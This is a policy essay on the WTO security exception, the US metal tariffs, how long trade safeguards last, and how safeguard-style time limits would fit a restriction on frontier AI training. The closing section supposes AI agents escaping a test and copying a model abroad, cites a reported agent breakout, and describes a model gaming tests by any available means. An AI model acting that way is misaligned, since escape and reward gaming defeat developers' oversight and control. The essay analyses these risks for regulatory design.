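On 9 December 2022, panels with the same three members ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. They found that the tariffs broke US tariff commitments and that the exemptions for some countries broke the rule of equal treatment. They also found the steel and aluminium quotas unlawful in the three cases that raised the point.

The panels then rejected the security defence. The United States argued that each government judges its own security needs and that no panel may review its decision. According to Kobayashi's Japanese commentary on China's case, the panel disagreed and itself defined war as armed conflict between states and an "emergency in international relations" as a situation at least comparable to war in gravity. It also required a link in time between the emergency and the measure.

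*Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), a post on the IELP Blog, notes that the emergency the United States described was global steel overcapacity. The United States could cite other governments that shared the concern, including the G7 leaders, who called in 2018 for action on excess steel capacity. The panel's report on China's complaint, WTO (2022), found that this did not establish an emergency of the required kind. Governments can agree that a problem is serious even when their relations are not close to breaking down.

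The complainants lost their safeguards claims. All four had relied on the Agreement on Safeguards, and all except Norway had argued that the tariffs also broke Article XIX. The panels held that the Agreement did not apply because the United States had acted under Article XXI. They found the tariffs unlawful on other grounds.

The same day, a spokesperson for the US Trade Representative said the United States did "not intend to remove" the duties (USTR 2022). President Bush had lifted steel tariffs in 2003, but at that time the EU was ready to retaliate and the WTO ruling against the tariffs was about to become binding.

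The United States appealed in January 2023 to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had refused since 2016 to agree to new appointments. According to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, the United States appealed every ruling it lost on the security exception in this way, so none of them took effect. The American ambassador defended the appeal in USTR's *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023). She objected that the panels would let a government protect itself only after irreparable damage, as if deterrence and preparation did not matter. She also promised to seek an official interpretation of Article XXI from the WTO's members.

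The ambassador did accept that security measures might call for some rebalancing. In her view, an affected country should bring a non-violation claim, arguing that the measure has taken away benefits the country expected, even if it breaks no rule. A government that loses such a case has to work towards an adjustment, such as compensation, but need not withdraw the measure. This remedy might therefore make a government give something up to keep a security tariff, but it sets no end date for the tariff.

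The IELP post discusses whether Norway, Switzerland and Turkey might retaliate based on the panel reports alone, but describes this as doubtful. India, which had complained in May 2018, instead ended its dispute by agreement with the United States in 2023 (WTO, *United States*, 2023).

### How the panels read Article 11.1(c)

In August 2023 a panel ruled against the extra duties China had imposed in retaliation, and in December another ruled against Turkey's. Both cases depended on Article 11.1(c) of the Agreement on Safeguards, under which the agreement does not apply to measures that a government has "sought, taken or maintained" under other provisions of the GATT.

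Turkey accepted that it could not use Article 8 against a measure covered by this clause. It argued that "pursuant to" means "consistent with", so if the tariffs did not meet the conditions of Article XXI, the clause did not cover them. They would then still be safeguards, and Turkey could retaliate.

The panel in Turkey's case read "pursuant to" as "under", so a measure could be taken pursuant to a provision without complying with it. It reasoned that a panel must decide which rules apply before deciding whether a government has obeyed them, and that Turkey's reading mixed up the two steps. The neighbouring paragraphs of Article 11.1 use phrases such as "conforms with" where the drafters wanted to require compliance. The French version of 11.1(c) uses *en vertu de*, which means "by virtue of", while the Spanish phrase is consistent with either the panel's reading or Turkey's. The drafting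 history also supported the panel's reading, since texts from 1990 referred to measures "consistent with" other GATT provisions, and negotiators had replaced those words by December 1991.

The panel then asked whether the United States had acted under Article XXI. It agreed with Turkey that it could not decide this from a label in domestic law alone, so it also looked at how the tariffs worked. Trump had exempted countries because of their security relationships with the United States. The tariffs covered metals with uses in defence and infrastructure, and companies could seek exclusions on security grounds. American officials had also told WTO bodies that they were relying on Article XXI.

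Turkey's best evidence did not persuade the panel that the tariffs were safeguards. The panel treated the steelmakers' economic health as part of the security argument, because the Commerce Department had linked it to the capacity needed in an emergency. It considered the defence memorandum relevant to a separate question, whether the tariffs met the conditions of Article XXI. Since the tariffs were not safeguards, Article 8 gave Turkey no right to retaliate.

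The United States welcomed both rulings. SteelOrbis' *WTO decides against Chinese countermeasures on US Section 232* (2023) reported that, after the ruling on China, US officials said the panel had recognized that the tariffs were security measures. Eight months earlier, they had denied that the WTO could judge such matters. China appealed in September, as MSCI's *China Appeals WTO Section 232 Ruling* (2023) reported, so there was no binding ruling on its retaliation either.

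### The argument returns in 2025 and 2026

After Trump expanded the tariffs, several WTO members again notified the Committee on Safeguards that they might suspend concessions. The United States responded at the Committee's meeting on 27 October 2025, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *WTO members review safeguard actions, discuss proposals to suspend concessions* (2025). At the same meeting, the United Kingdom and Canada discussed a British proposal to retaliate against certain Canadian measures.

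On 27 April 2026, the United States repeated that the tariffs were not safeguards and that it maintained them under Article XXI. It said other members therefore had no basis for requesting consultations or suspending concessions under the Agreement on Safeguards. India disagreed, saying that the tariffs' characteristics brought them within the Agreement. Freight News' *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products* reports that Brazil and China raised wider concerns about the trading system.

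India took the position that the panels had rejected in 2022 and 2023. But a panel's interpretation binds only the parties to a case, and only after WTO members adopt its report. The Committee could not decide who was right either. A notification at least lets a country claim that it acted within Article 8's 90-day limit, and each tariff increase arguably gives it a new measure to respond to.

### Classing a tariff by its effects

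If WTO judges had classed the metal tariffs by their effects, as safeguards, the United States could have extended them beyond March 2022 only by showing that its steel and aluminium producers were adjusting. It could not have doubled the rates in 2025, because safeguards must be loosened over time. The tariffs would have had to end by March 2026, and the United States could not have imposed a new safeguard on the same products until March 2034.

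This approach fits the aim, stated in the preamble to the Agreement on Safeguards, of restoring "multilateral control" and eliminating measures that escape it. The drafters had seen governments use voluntary export restraints to avoid Article XIX. If governments can avoid the new limits by claiming a security motive, those claims would serve the same purpose as the export restraints did.

But effects alone are a poor test of whether a measure is a safeguard, because most trade restrictions help some domestic industry. An anti-dumping duty protects producers from injury by imports, but is not considered a safeguard for that reason. A ban on buying ammunition from a hostile country would also help domestic ammunition makers. If that made it a safeguard, the government would have to start loosening it within a few years and end it after eight, even if the two countries were still at war.

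In USTR's *U.S. Oral Closing Statement* (2021) in the EU's case, the United States admitted that it had exceeded its concessions to counter the effects of imports on its own industry, but denied that this was enough to make the duties safeguards. In Turkey's case, it warned that a country could otherwise call almost any GATT breach by another country a safeguard and retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

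Adding purpose to the test, as Turkey did, resolves the case of the ammunition ban but not cases with mixed motives. The Commerce Department wanted healthier steelmakers for the sake of security. A judge would have to decide whether the economic aim or the security aim mattered more, and a government can usually present the economic aim as a means to security.

### Classing a tariff by the rule a government invokes

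The panels' approach is easier to apply and closer to the treaty's wording. It does not automatically excuse a government, which must still meet the conditions of the provision it invokes. The tariffs did not meet the conditions of Article XXI, and if the 2022 rulings had become binding, the United States would have had to comply long before the eight years ran out. An exception limited to war and comparable emergencies is in one way stricter than a safeguard, because a government may not use it even for a day without such an emergency.

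The panels ruled more than four and a half years after the tariffs took effect, which is longer than the initial period allowed for any safeguard. According to the later panels, the exporting countries had no right to retaliate under Article 8 during that time. A government can therefore gain years of protection by invoking a security exception that does not apply, even if the appeal system works. It also controls most of the evidence the panels used to identify the legal basis, since it writes the proclamations, chooses the exemptions and sends the notices to the WTO.

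Turkey's reading of "pursuant to" would have reduced that advantage. Once the security defence failed, the tariffs would have counted as safeguards that had already passed the four-year limit without an extension. It would then be risky for a government to invoke Article XXI on weak grounds. The drawback is that nobody would know which rules applied until the panel ruled on the defence, and in the meantime exporters would retaliate based on their own guesses.

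Neither approach would have ended the tariffs without a working appeal system or a credible threat of retaliation. If the panels had ruled in 2022 that the tariffs were unlawful safeguards, the United States could still have appealed, but its trading partners would have had a stronger legal basis for the retaliation they had already begun.

### Anti-dumping duties, renewable every five years

A government can protect an industry for more than eight years without a security argument. Under the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, an anti-dumping duty expires after five years unless the authorities find in a review that dumping and injury would be likely to continue or recur without it. They can renew the duty for another five years each time they make this finding, with no limit on the number of renewals.

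| | Safeguard | Anti-dumping duty | Section 232 tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government must find | Increased imports cause or threaten serious injury | Exporters are dumping and causing injury | Imports threaten national security |
| When it lapses without renewal | After four years at most | After five years | Never |
| Maximum life | Eight years, or ten for developing countries | None | None |
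| Must it loosen over time? | Yes, if it lasts more than a year | No | No |
| Waiting period afterwards | At least two years, with an exception for very short measures | None | None |

The renewal test is easier to meet than the test for extending a safeguard, because the industry does not have to be adjusting. The authorities also have to forecast what exporters would do without the duty, because if it has worked, those exporters have stopped dumping or left the market. The duty may stay in force during the review, even past the fifth anniversary.

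An anti-dumping duty applies to particular exporters, so it is narrower than a safeguard or a section 232 tariff, and it may not exceed the margin by which they undercut the normal price. Many such duties already protected the American steel industry in 2018, and the Commerce Department counted the trade cases behind them as evidence that imports were hurting the industry. When buyers switch to exporters the duties don't cover, the industry has to ask for new duties or for a tariff on all exporters.

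However, when a product has only a few important suppliers, a duty that can be renewed may outlast every other measure. US duties on Chinese solar products began before the solar safeguard and have outlasted it. Their next five-year review is due around 2031, about 19 years after they began.

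## Motorcycles, washing machines and the wider record: do industries adjust before protection ends?

Governments have usually ended safeguards by the date the rules require, but it is harder to show that protected industries used the time to become competitive. The best-known success is Harley-Davidson, the American motorcycle maker, which recovered so well in the 1980s that it asked the government to end its protection early. Two economists later estimated that the tariff accounted for less than a tenth of that recovery. The American safeguard on washing machines brought new factories, but it cost consumers more than $800,000 a year for each job created.

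### Why a firm might invest before a deadline, or wait for an extension

A firm that expects to lose its tariff protection in four years has a reason to invest in cutting its costs now, and the tariff gives it some of the money to do so. If protection were permanent, the firm could put off that investment indefinitely.

This reasoning depends on the firm believing that the tariff will end on schedule. If the industry is still weak at the deadline, ending the tariff may close factories, so a government that sincerely planned to end it may prefer to extend it. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the government will later want to abandon the policy that was best to announce at the start.

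Matsuyama (1990), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game*, modelled temporary protection as a contest of timing between a government and a single firm. The government tries to make the firm invest by threatening to open the market. In one equilibrium, the threat works and protection lasts exactly as long as it should. But that equilibrium is not "renegotiation-proof". If the firm failed to invest, both sides would have reason to drop the threat and start again, so a firm that expects this has little reason to fear the deadline.

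A protected firm may profit from staying uncompetitive. In *Inconsistencia dinámica de los programas proteccionistas* (1989), Tornell described a protected industry that invests too little in cutting its costs so that the government will renew its protection.

Miyagiwa and Ohno (1999), in *Credibility of Protection and Incentives to Innovate*, found that temporary protection can leave a firm investing less in research than it would under free trade. This happens when the firm expects an extension if it has not innovated by the deadline, and its investment then eventually falls to zero. It also happens when the firm suspects that innovating will lead the government to remove the tariff early.

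### A firm choosing between investing and lobbying

Suppose a bootmaker has four years of tariff protection. It earns $10 million a year with the tariff and would earn nothing without it. Modernizing for $24 million would let it earn $8 million a year without the tariff, but it must modernize before the tariff ends, because it could not raise the money afterwards. Ignoring interest, modernizing would bring in $32 million over the four years after the tariff ends, $8 million more than it cost, so the firm will modernize if it is sure that the tariff will end.

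Suppose the firm can instead stay as it is and spend $4 million lobbying for four more years of protection, which would be worth $40 million. With an even chance of success, lobbying would gain it $16 million on average after the $4 million cost, twice the gain from modernizing. The firm will prefer to lobby whenever it thinks the chance of an extension is above 30 per cent.

The Agreement on Safeguards tries to prevent this by allowing an extension only if there is evidence that the industry is adjusting. Suppose a $6 million upgrade would satisfy officials but leave the bootmaker unable to compete. Lobbying would then cost $10 million, including the upgrade, and the firm would choose it only if it thought the chance of success was above 45 per cent. The condition makes doing nothing less attractive, but it also gives the firm a reason to adjust only partly, since a fully competitive industry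 could not show that it still needed protection.

The bootmaker also has a reason to delay. If it modernized after two years and the government responded by ending the tariff, it would earn $8 million instead of $10 million in each of the next two years, so it would do better to wait until just before the deadline. An earlier paper, *Closing the Technology Gap Under Protection* (Miyagiwa and Ohno, 1995), found that protection lasting only until a firm adopts new technology always delays adoption. The mid-term review creates some of this risk because it can lead a government to withdraw a safeguard early.

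The eight-year cap takes away the bootmaker's second chance to lobby for an extension. But if the firm expects an anti-dumping duty to follow, it faces the same choice again with different odds.

Other models give more reason for hope. Miravete's *Time-Consistent Protection with Learning by Doing* covers industries whose costs fall as they gain production experience. In its model, this effect is enough to overcome the government's inability to commit to a tariff policy. A firm that learns by producing does not have to decide separately to invest, so it has less opportunity to delay cutting its costs.

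Theory also gives some support to progressive liberalization. *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection*, a more recent working paper, assumes that only the industry knows whether it has cut its costs. The best policy in that case is to reduce protection over time, and to give less of it than if the government could see those costs. Governments that impose safeguards are often in this position, since much of their evidence comes from the companies asking for help.

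### Motorcycles: Harley-Davidson asks for the tariff to end

Harley-Davidson's sales fell from a record $289 million in 1980 to just over $200 million in 1982, according to a Cato Institute paper. That September it asked for protection from imports. The ITC found a threat of serious injury, mainly because importers, dealers and manufacturers held enough unsold heavy motorcycles to supply the American market for about a year.

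President Ronald Reagan imposed a five-year safeguard on motorcycles with engines over 700 cubic centimetres (cc), starting on 16 April 1983. Today's treaty would allow only four years at first. The safeguard added an extra tariff to the ordinary 4.4 per cent. In his *Message to the Congress on Heavyweight Motorcycle Imports* (1983), Reagan accepted the ITC's proposal to cut the extra tariff steeply each year, but he added quotas exempt from it so that small foreign producers could keep selling.

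| Year beginning 16 April | Extra tariff | Total tariff beyond the quota | Japan's quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 45% | 49.4% | 6,000 |
| 1984 | 35% | 39.4% | 7,000 |
| 1985 | 20% | 24.4% | 8,000 |
| 1986 | 15% | 19.4% | 9,000 |
| 1987 | 10% | 14.4% | 10,000 |

In a memorandum issued the same day, Reagan (1983) ordered a review, within two years, of how well the tariff was working and what Harley was doing to adjust.

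On 20 March 1987 Harley asked the government to end the safeguard at once. Its unions and Honda, which made motorcycles in Ohio, supported the request. The ITC advised in June that ending the tariff would have no significant effect on the industry, and Reagan (1987) ended it about six months early in a proclamation dated 9 October.

Harley gave up very little, because the last six months made up only about 4 per cent of the protection originally planned, measured by adding up the extra tariff rates for each year. Harley was also preparing to sell two million new shares, which it registered in May, and a public show of confidence may have been worth more to it than a 10 per cent tariff on its rivals. Even so, few protected companies have asked to lose their protection.

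### What Harley changed, and what the rest of the industry did

USITC's *Heavyweight Motorcycles* (1987) describes large changes at Harley. The share of its motorcycles that came off the assembly line without defects rose from only half in 1981 to 99 per cent by 1987. Harley had also cut its stocks of parts, introduced a more reliable engine, reorganized its debts and bought a maker of recreational vehicles to broaden its income.

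The figures for the industry as a whole were less encouraging. The ITC had counted Honda's and Kawasaki's American factories as part of the domestic industry, although Harley claimed to be its only member. Together the three companies raised their share of motorcycles sold from 30 per cent in 1982 to 63 per cent in 1986. But the market halved, so they sold almost the same number of motorcycles, and in 1986 they used only 44 per cent of their capacity, slightly less than in 1982.

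Alfred Eckes, the only commissioner who had taken part in the original investigation, supported ending the tariff but doubted that the improvement would last. Harley still had heavy debts and had not installed robots, and the industry's motorcycle operations were losing money again, as they had in 1982. Imports' market share had risen 13 percentage points in 1986 as the tariff fell. Eckes also complained that no domestic producer had appeared at the public hearing. He argued that the public had paid for the protection for more than four years and should have had a chance to learn whether it had worked.

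### How much the tariff contributed

Kitano and Ohashi (2007), in *Did US Safeguards Resuscitate Harley-Davidson in the 1980s?*, tried to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard. They used sales, prices and features of individual motorcycle models to estimate how buyers chose between them, and then estimated what each model cost to make. They used these estimates to simulate the market with only the ordinary 4.4 per cent tariff on large Japanese motorcycles.

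In the simulation, the safeguard raised the prices of large Japanese motorcycles by more than 20 per cent in 1983 and cut Japanese companies' sales by 18 per cent. But it accounted for at most 8 per cent of Harley's sales and profits. In an earlier version of the paper, Kitano and Ohashi put the figure at 6 per cent.

The effect was small because few buyers saw a Japanese motorcycle as a substitute for a Harley. Harley mostly made machines with engines above 900 cc, while most of the Japanese imports covered by the tariff were between 700 and 850 cc. Harley's prices were about 70 per cent higher and rose faster than Japanese prices, yet its sales grew. When the tariff made a Japanese motorcycle more expensive, buyers were more likely to choose a smaller Japanese model or no motorcycle than to buy a Harley.

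If anything, the simulation exaggerates the effect, because it assumes every large Japanese motorcycle was subject to the full safeguard tariff. Some were imported within the quota, some were made in Nebraska or Ohio, and dealers were still selling machines imported before April 1983. Japanese companies also sold more motorcycles just below the 700 cc limit. Motorcycles under that size rose from 43 per cent of the companies' sales to over 60 per cent in 1983.

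The tariff might still have encouraged Harley to improve its products. Kitano and Ohashi estimated that without better models, Harley's sales would have dropped to a tenth of their actual level by 1987. They also estimated that the tariff raised Harley's gain from innovating by about 10 per cent, or roughly $700,000 a year in 1983 prices. The tariff could have changed whether Harley innovated only if the cost of innovating fell between the gain without the tariff and the slightly larger gain with it.

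The timing also suggests that the deadline did not cause the investment. In 1981, Harley's managers bought the company from its parent and began developing new models. The government had rejected the company's anti-dumping complaint a few years earlier, so the managers had little reason to expect the 1983 tariff.

The estimate probably leaves out the benefit of having time to recover from a financial crisis. A small increase in revenue, or lenders' expectation that protection will continue, may save a company close to bankruptcy, and a model of motorcycle prices would not detect that. Harley's recovery therefore shows that an industry can adjust during a safeguard, but it is weak evidence that the safeguard caused the adjustment.

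### Washing machines: the tariff of 2018

Whirlpool, an American appliance maker, had already won anti-dumping duties on washing machines from South Korea in 2012 and from China in 2016. Neither stopped the imports for long, because its Korean rivals, Samsung and LG, moved production for the American market from South Korea to China, and then to Thailand and Vietnam. In May 2017 Whirlpool asked for a safeguard, which would cover imports from nearly every country at once.

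President Donald Trump imposed a safeguard on washing machines for three years from 7 February 2018, the same day as the solar safeguard. In January 2021 he extended it for two more years, and it ended in February 2023. Imports within the washing-machine quota still paid an extra tariff, though at a lower rate, while those within the motorcycle quota were exempt.

| Year beginning 7 February | First 1.2 million machines | Further machines |
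|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20% | 50% |
| 2019 | 18% | 45% |
| 2020 | 16% | 40% |
| 2021 | 15% | 35% |
| 2022 | 14% | 30% |

Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot (2020), in *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy*, measured the safeguard's effect on shoppers by comparing washing-machine prices with those of other household appliances that faced no new tariff. The comparison helped separate its effect from changes that affected all appliances, such as stronger demand.

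Washing machine prices rose by nearly 12 per cent, or about $86 each, after the 2018 tariff. After the earlier anti-dumping duties, prices had changed little or even fallen, because Samsung and LG could supply the market from another country. A safeguard closes off that route, so it helps the domestic industry more but also costs everyone else more.

Dryer prices rose by a similar percentage, about $92 each, although dryers faced no safeguard tariff. Americans often buy a washer and dryer as a matching pair, so manufacturers and shops could spread the increase over both. A household buying a pair paid about $178 more. American brands also raised their prices, since their competitors had become more expensive.

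Together these increases cost consumers roughly $1.5 billion a year, about 18 times the roughly $82 million the government collected from the tariff. Most of the rest went to manufacturers and shops, or covered the higher cost of making washing machines in the United States.

Flaaen and colleagues credited the tariff with about 1,800 new American jobs, most of them at new factories that Samsung opened in South Carolina and LG in Tennessee. They estimated that each job cost consumers about $815,000 a year after subtracting the tariff revenue, many times what a factory worker earns.

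The true cost per job could be higher or lower than the estimate for 2018. LG had announced its factory in February 2017, before Whirlpool asked for the safeguard, so some of the jobs might have come anyway. But a factory lasts longer than a five-year tariff, and if the jobs continue after prices return to normal, the cost for each year of work is lower.

The new factories also make it harder to say whether the industry adjusted. The treaty defines a domestic industry by where it produces, so an LG washing machine made in Tennessee counts as much as a Whirlpool one made in Ohio. By that standard, the American industry gained modern capacity. But Whirlpool had asked for relief from LG and Samsung, and by 2023 both were making washing machines in the United States, where no safeguard could affect them. Honda and Kawasaki had similarly been able to avoid the motorcycle tariff by producing in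 Ohio and Nebraska.

### Counting safeguards since 1995

The WTO's count of 213 safeguards from 1995 to 2023 roughly indicates how often governments use them, but not how long they last. The safeguards dataset counts investigations and measures by country and by sector. Working out the average length, or the share that governments extended, would require tracing each safeguard through its notifications, including any early withdrawal.

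Opening an investigation doesn't commit a government to a tariff, so the number of investigations is a better guide to how many industries ask for help than to how many get it. Investigations have become much more common since 2022. In a count for IELP Blog, Simon Lester found that governments opened 4 that year, 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 21 in 2026 by June. Two later investigations, into pork in the Philippines and composite materials in the EU, bring the 2026 total to at least 23. The record of 34, set in 2002, may therefore stand, although Lester thought in June that governments were on course to break it.

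Twelve WTO members opened the 21 investigations on Lester's list. Madagascar opened four, on products from fruit juice to plastic pipes, and Türkiye opened three. Lester saw no pattern in the products. He thought Chinese exports were part of the explanation but probably not all of it.

The record year offers another possible explanation. After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002, the EU, China and other governments opened their own steel investigations, partly because they feared that steel shut out of the American market would come to theirs. The EU gave the same reason for its steel safeguard in 2018. The American tariff increases of 2025 may be having a similar effect. If so, some of the new safeguards respond to other countries' restrictions as much as to sudden weakness in the industries they protect.

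Five countries (Indonesia, Madagascar, Morocco, South Africa and Türkiye) accounted for almost 60 per cent of the actions under review at the October 2026 meeting of the Committee on Safeguards, according to the WTO. All five may be able to use the longer limit for developing countries, so a safeguard that one of them imposes in 2027 could last until 2037.

### A second safeguard on the same product

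The waiting period delays a second safeguard but does not prevent one. After its first steel duty ended in March 2018, India could have imposed another from September 2020, but did not until April 2025, so the waiting period probably made little difference. India's anti-dumping duties had made a second safeguard less urgent. But JSW Steel applied for both safeguards, which suggests that the first did not leave it confident that it could manage without help.

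A second application doesn't always mean the first safeguard failed. An industry could adjust fully to one surge of imports and then face a different one years later, caused by a new recession or a new foreign subsidy. Under the treaty, the government has to show serious injury again, but it doesn't have to show whether the earlier safeguard worked or explain why the industry needs help a second time.

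For a firm deciding whether to invest, a future safeguard is worth less than an extension, because the firm must first survive the waiting period and then persuade the government to investigate again. In the bootmaker's case, a four-year safeguard followed by a four-year wait would remove the whole $40 million that made lobbying attractive, unless the government offered some other protection in the meantime.

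### Did the measure end, did protection end, and did the industry adjust?

A safeguard can end on time while the industry keeps other protection, and an industry can lose all protection without having adjusted. The table separates these outcomes for six safeguards that have ended. These are prominent cases, several from large and politically powerful industries, so they are not a fair sample of the 213.

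| Safeguard | How it ended | Special protection afterwards | Evidence of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US motorcycles, 1983–1987 | Six months early, at Harley's request | None that continued the safeguard | Strong for Harley, weak for the industry as a whole |
| US steel, 2002–2003 | Early, after a WTO ruling | Anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties, then the national-security tariffs of 2018 | The government again judged the industry too weak in 2018 |
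| Indian hot-rolled steel, 2015–2018 | On schedule | Anti-dumping duties, then a new safeguard in 2025 | Producers asked for protection again in 2024 |
| US washing machines, 2018–2023 | After one extension | Tariffs on their steel content from June 2025 | New factories, mostly Korean-owned |
| US solar panels, 2018–2026 | At the eight-year cap | Anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties | Growth in panel making, with other duties still in place |
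| EU steel, 2018–2026 | Just before the eight-year cap | Smaller quotas and a higher duty | The Commission said the industry still needed protection |

All six safeguards ended within the eight-year limit. This is an improvement on the emergency restrictions before 1995, a few of which lasted for decades. But in five of the six cases, the industry kept other special protection or got it again later.

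The washing-machine case shows that the waiting period may matter little once a government turns to another law. Because the safeguard lasted five years, the United States may not impose another on washing machines until February 2028. But in June 2025 it extended its national-security tariff on steel to the steel in imported washing machines, without any finding that imports had injured washing-machine makers.

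American steel already had other protection before its safeguard began. When the safeguard ended in 2003, many anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on particular steel products from particular countries stayed in force. An American steelmaker in 2002 therefore had good reason to expect some protection to continue, even if it believed the safeguard itself would end by its three-year deadline.

Adjustment is the hardest of the three outcomes to judge, partly because people mean different things by it. An industry that closes its least efficient factories and needs no more help has adjusted in the treaty's sense, although its owners and workers would be unlikely to call that a success. Governments tend to look instead for new investment, higher output and more jobs, but an industry that still depends on protection can show all of these.

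The effect of the deadline itself is also hard to measure. Economists would need to compare similar industries with and without a believable end date, or find a sudden change in how likely an extension seemed. The motorcycle study tests the effect of the tariff, and the washing-machine study tests a tariff's effect on prices and jobs, but neither tests whether firms invested because they expected protection to end.

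## Would these time limits suit a restriction on frontier AI training?

A safeguard's procedure would suit a temporary restriction on AI training better than its time limits would. A regulator could halt training based on preliminary evidence, then investigate, publish its reasons and review them on a schedule. But a safeguard must end after eight years even if the industry still needs it, because the treaty's drafters feared permanent protection. With AI, ending a restriction while the danger remains may be a worse mistake than keeping it too long.

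Developers train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it on thousands of specialized chips. The first and largest stage is pretraining. A training restriction would halt or limit the training of the most capable models, known as frontier models. Supporters mostly worry that these models will help criminals carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or will escape their developers' control.

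### How existing proposals end

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the laboratories did not, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter set no maximum length for the pause.

*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a draft Senate bill, quotes that letter and a 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. The statement's signatories wanted superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe to build. The bill would stop AI data centres from being built until Congress passed a later law that "expressly terminates" the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and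 AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI temporarily. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also gives no end date for the ban and no maximum length for the pause.

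Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, drafted a treaty for many countries in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to hold back dangerous AI development until it can go ahead without the risks they describe, including human extinction. This restriction, too, would end when a condition is met rather than on a set date.

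Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely the model behaves as people intend. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

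| Proposal or decision | When it ends |
|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | After at least six months |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | When a later law expressly ends it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Never |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | When a new department has staff and rules |
| MIRI's draft treaty | When AI development can proceed without the listed risks |
| Anthropic's training delay | After at least six weeks, with January as the planned date |

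The two periods in the table are minimums, which the AI proposals include to keep companies from resuming training too soon. The Agreement on Safeguards sets maximums because trade negotiators worried that governments would keep restrictions too long.

AI companies' earlier promises were also conditional. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes pledges by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023. Each company would decide for itself whether it had reached that point.

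### A training restriction on the safeguards pattern

Suppose a country with several leading AI companies copied the safeguards rules almost unchanged. Its regulator could halt all large training runs for up to 200 days if it had clear evidence of serious harm, or a threat of it, and delay would cause damage that was hard to repair. The halt would cover every company, as a safeguard covers imports from every source.

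To continue the restriction, the regulator would have to hear from companies and the public and publish a report explaining its reasons. The restriction could last four years from the first day of the halt. It would cap the computing used in a training run, and the cap would have to rise at regular intervals. The regulator could extend the restriction to eight years if it found that the danger continued and that companies were making progress on safety. After the restriction ended, the regulator would have to wait as long as it had lasted before imposing another.

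Suppose that on 1 March 2027, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) break out of a test at one company and copy an unreleased model to computers abroad. Part of this already happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

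In the example, the company discovers the escape after nine days and the regulator halts training on 10 March. Investigators find two causes. The company had left a network connection open, which it closes in April. The model had also learned to pursue high test scores by any available means, and nobody can tell whether a larger model would do the same. In September the regulator replaces the halt with a ceiling on the size of training runs, set at the largest run completed so far and scheduled to double each March.

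| Date | Deadline or change under the copied rules |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2027 | Provisional halt begins |
| 25 September 2027 | Provisional halt must end |
| 10 March 2028 | Ceiling doubles for the first time |
| 9 March 2029 | Mid-term review due |
| 9 March 2031 | First period ends |
| 9 March 2035 | Extended restriction must end |
| 10 March 2043 | Regulator may impose a new restriction |

The provisional halt works well because it stops other companies from training larger models with the same fault while investigators find out what happened, and its deadline makes the regulator publish a case for any further restriction.

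Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability each year. By the mid-term review in March 2029, companies would need only a quarter as much, and the ceiling would already have doubled, so the limit would in practice be eight times looser than at the start. The regulator would have to lower the ceiling just to make the limit as strict as it was in 2027, but the copied rules allow it only to loosen or withdraw the restriction.

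The extension test causes a worse problem in 2031. Under the Agreement on Safeguards, an industry that has done nothing to adjust should lose its protection. That threat makes sense because the industry wants to keep the protection. But most AI companies would probably want a training restriction to end. If they made no progress on safety, the regulator could not extend the restriction, and they would be free to train larger models while the danger remained. A sensible rule would instead loosen the restriction only as companies made progress.

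### Two hundred days at the current pace of AI

The time limits suit AI even less well than the rules do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of task a model can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and says a model can complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

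Two hundred days is about 6.6 months, or nearly two doublings. If a model could do an eight-hour task at the start, its successor could do a task of about 28 hours by the end. Four years is about thirteen doublings, which would turn eight hours into roughly 40 working years. This shows how much can change within the first period of a safeguard, but it is not a forecast, since few trends continue that long.

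This is the pace without a halt, which would presumably slow it by a large but unknown amount. But if a regulator investigated for 200 days while companies kept training, it would be judging models that their developers had already replaced.

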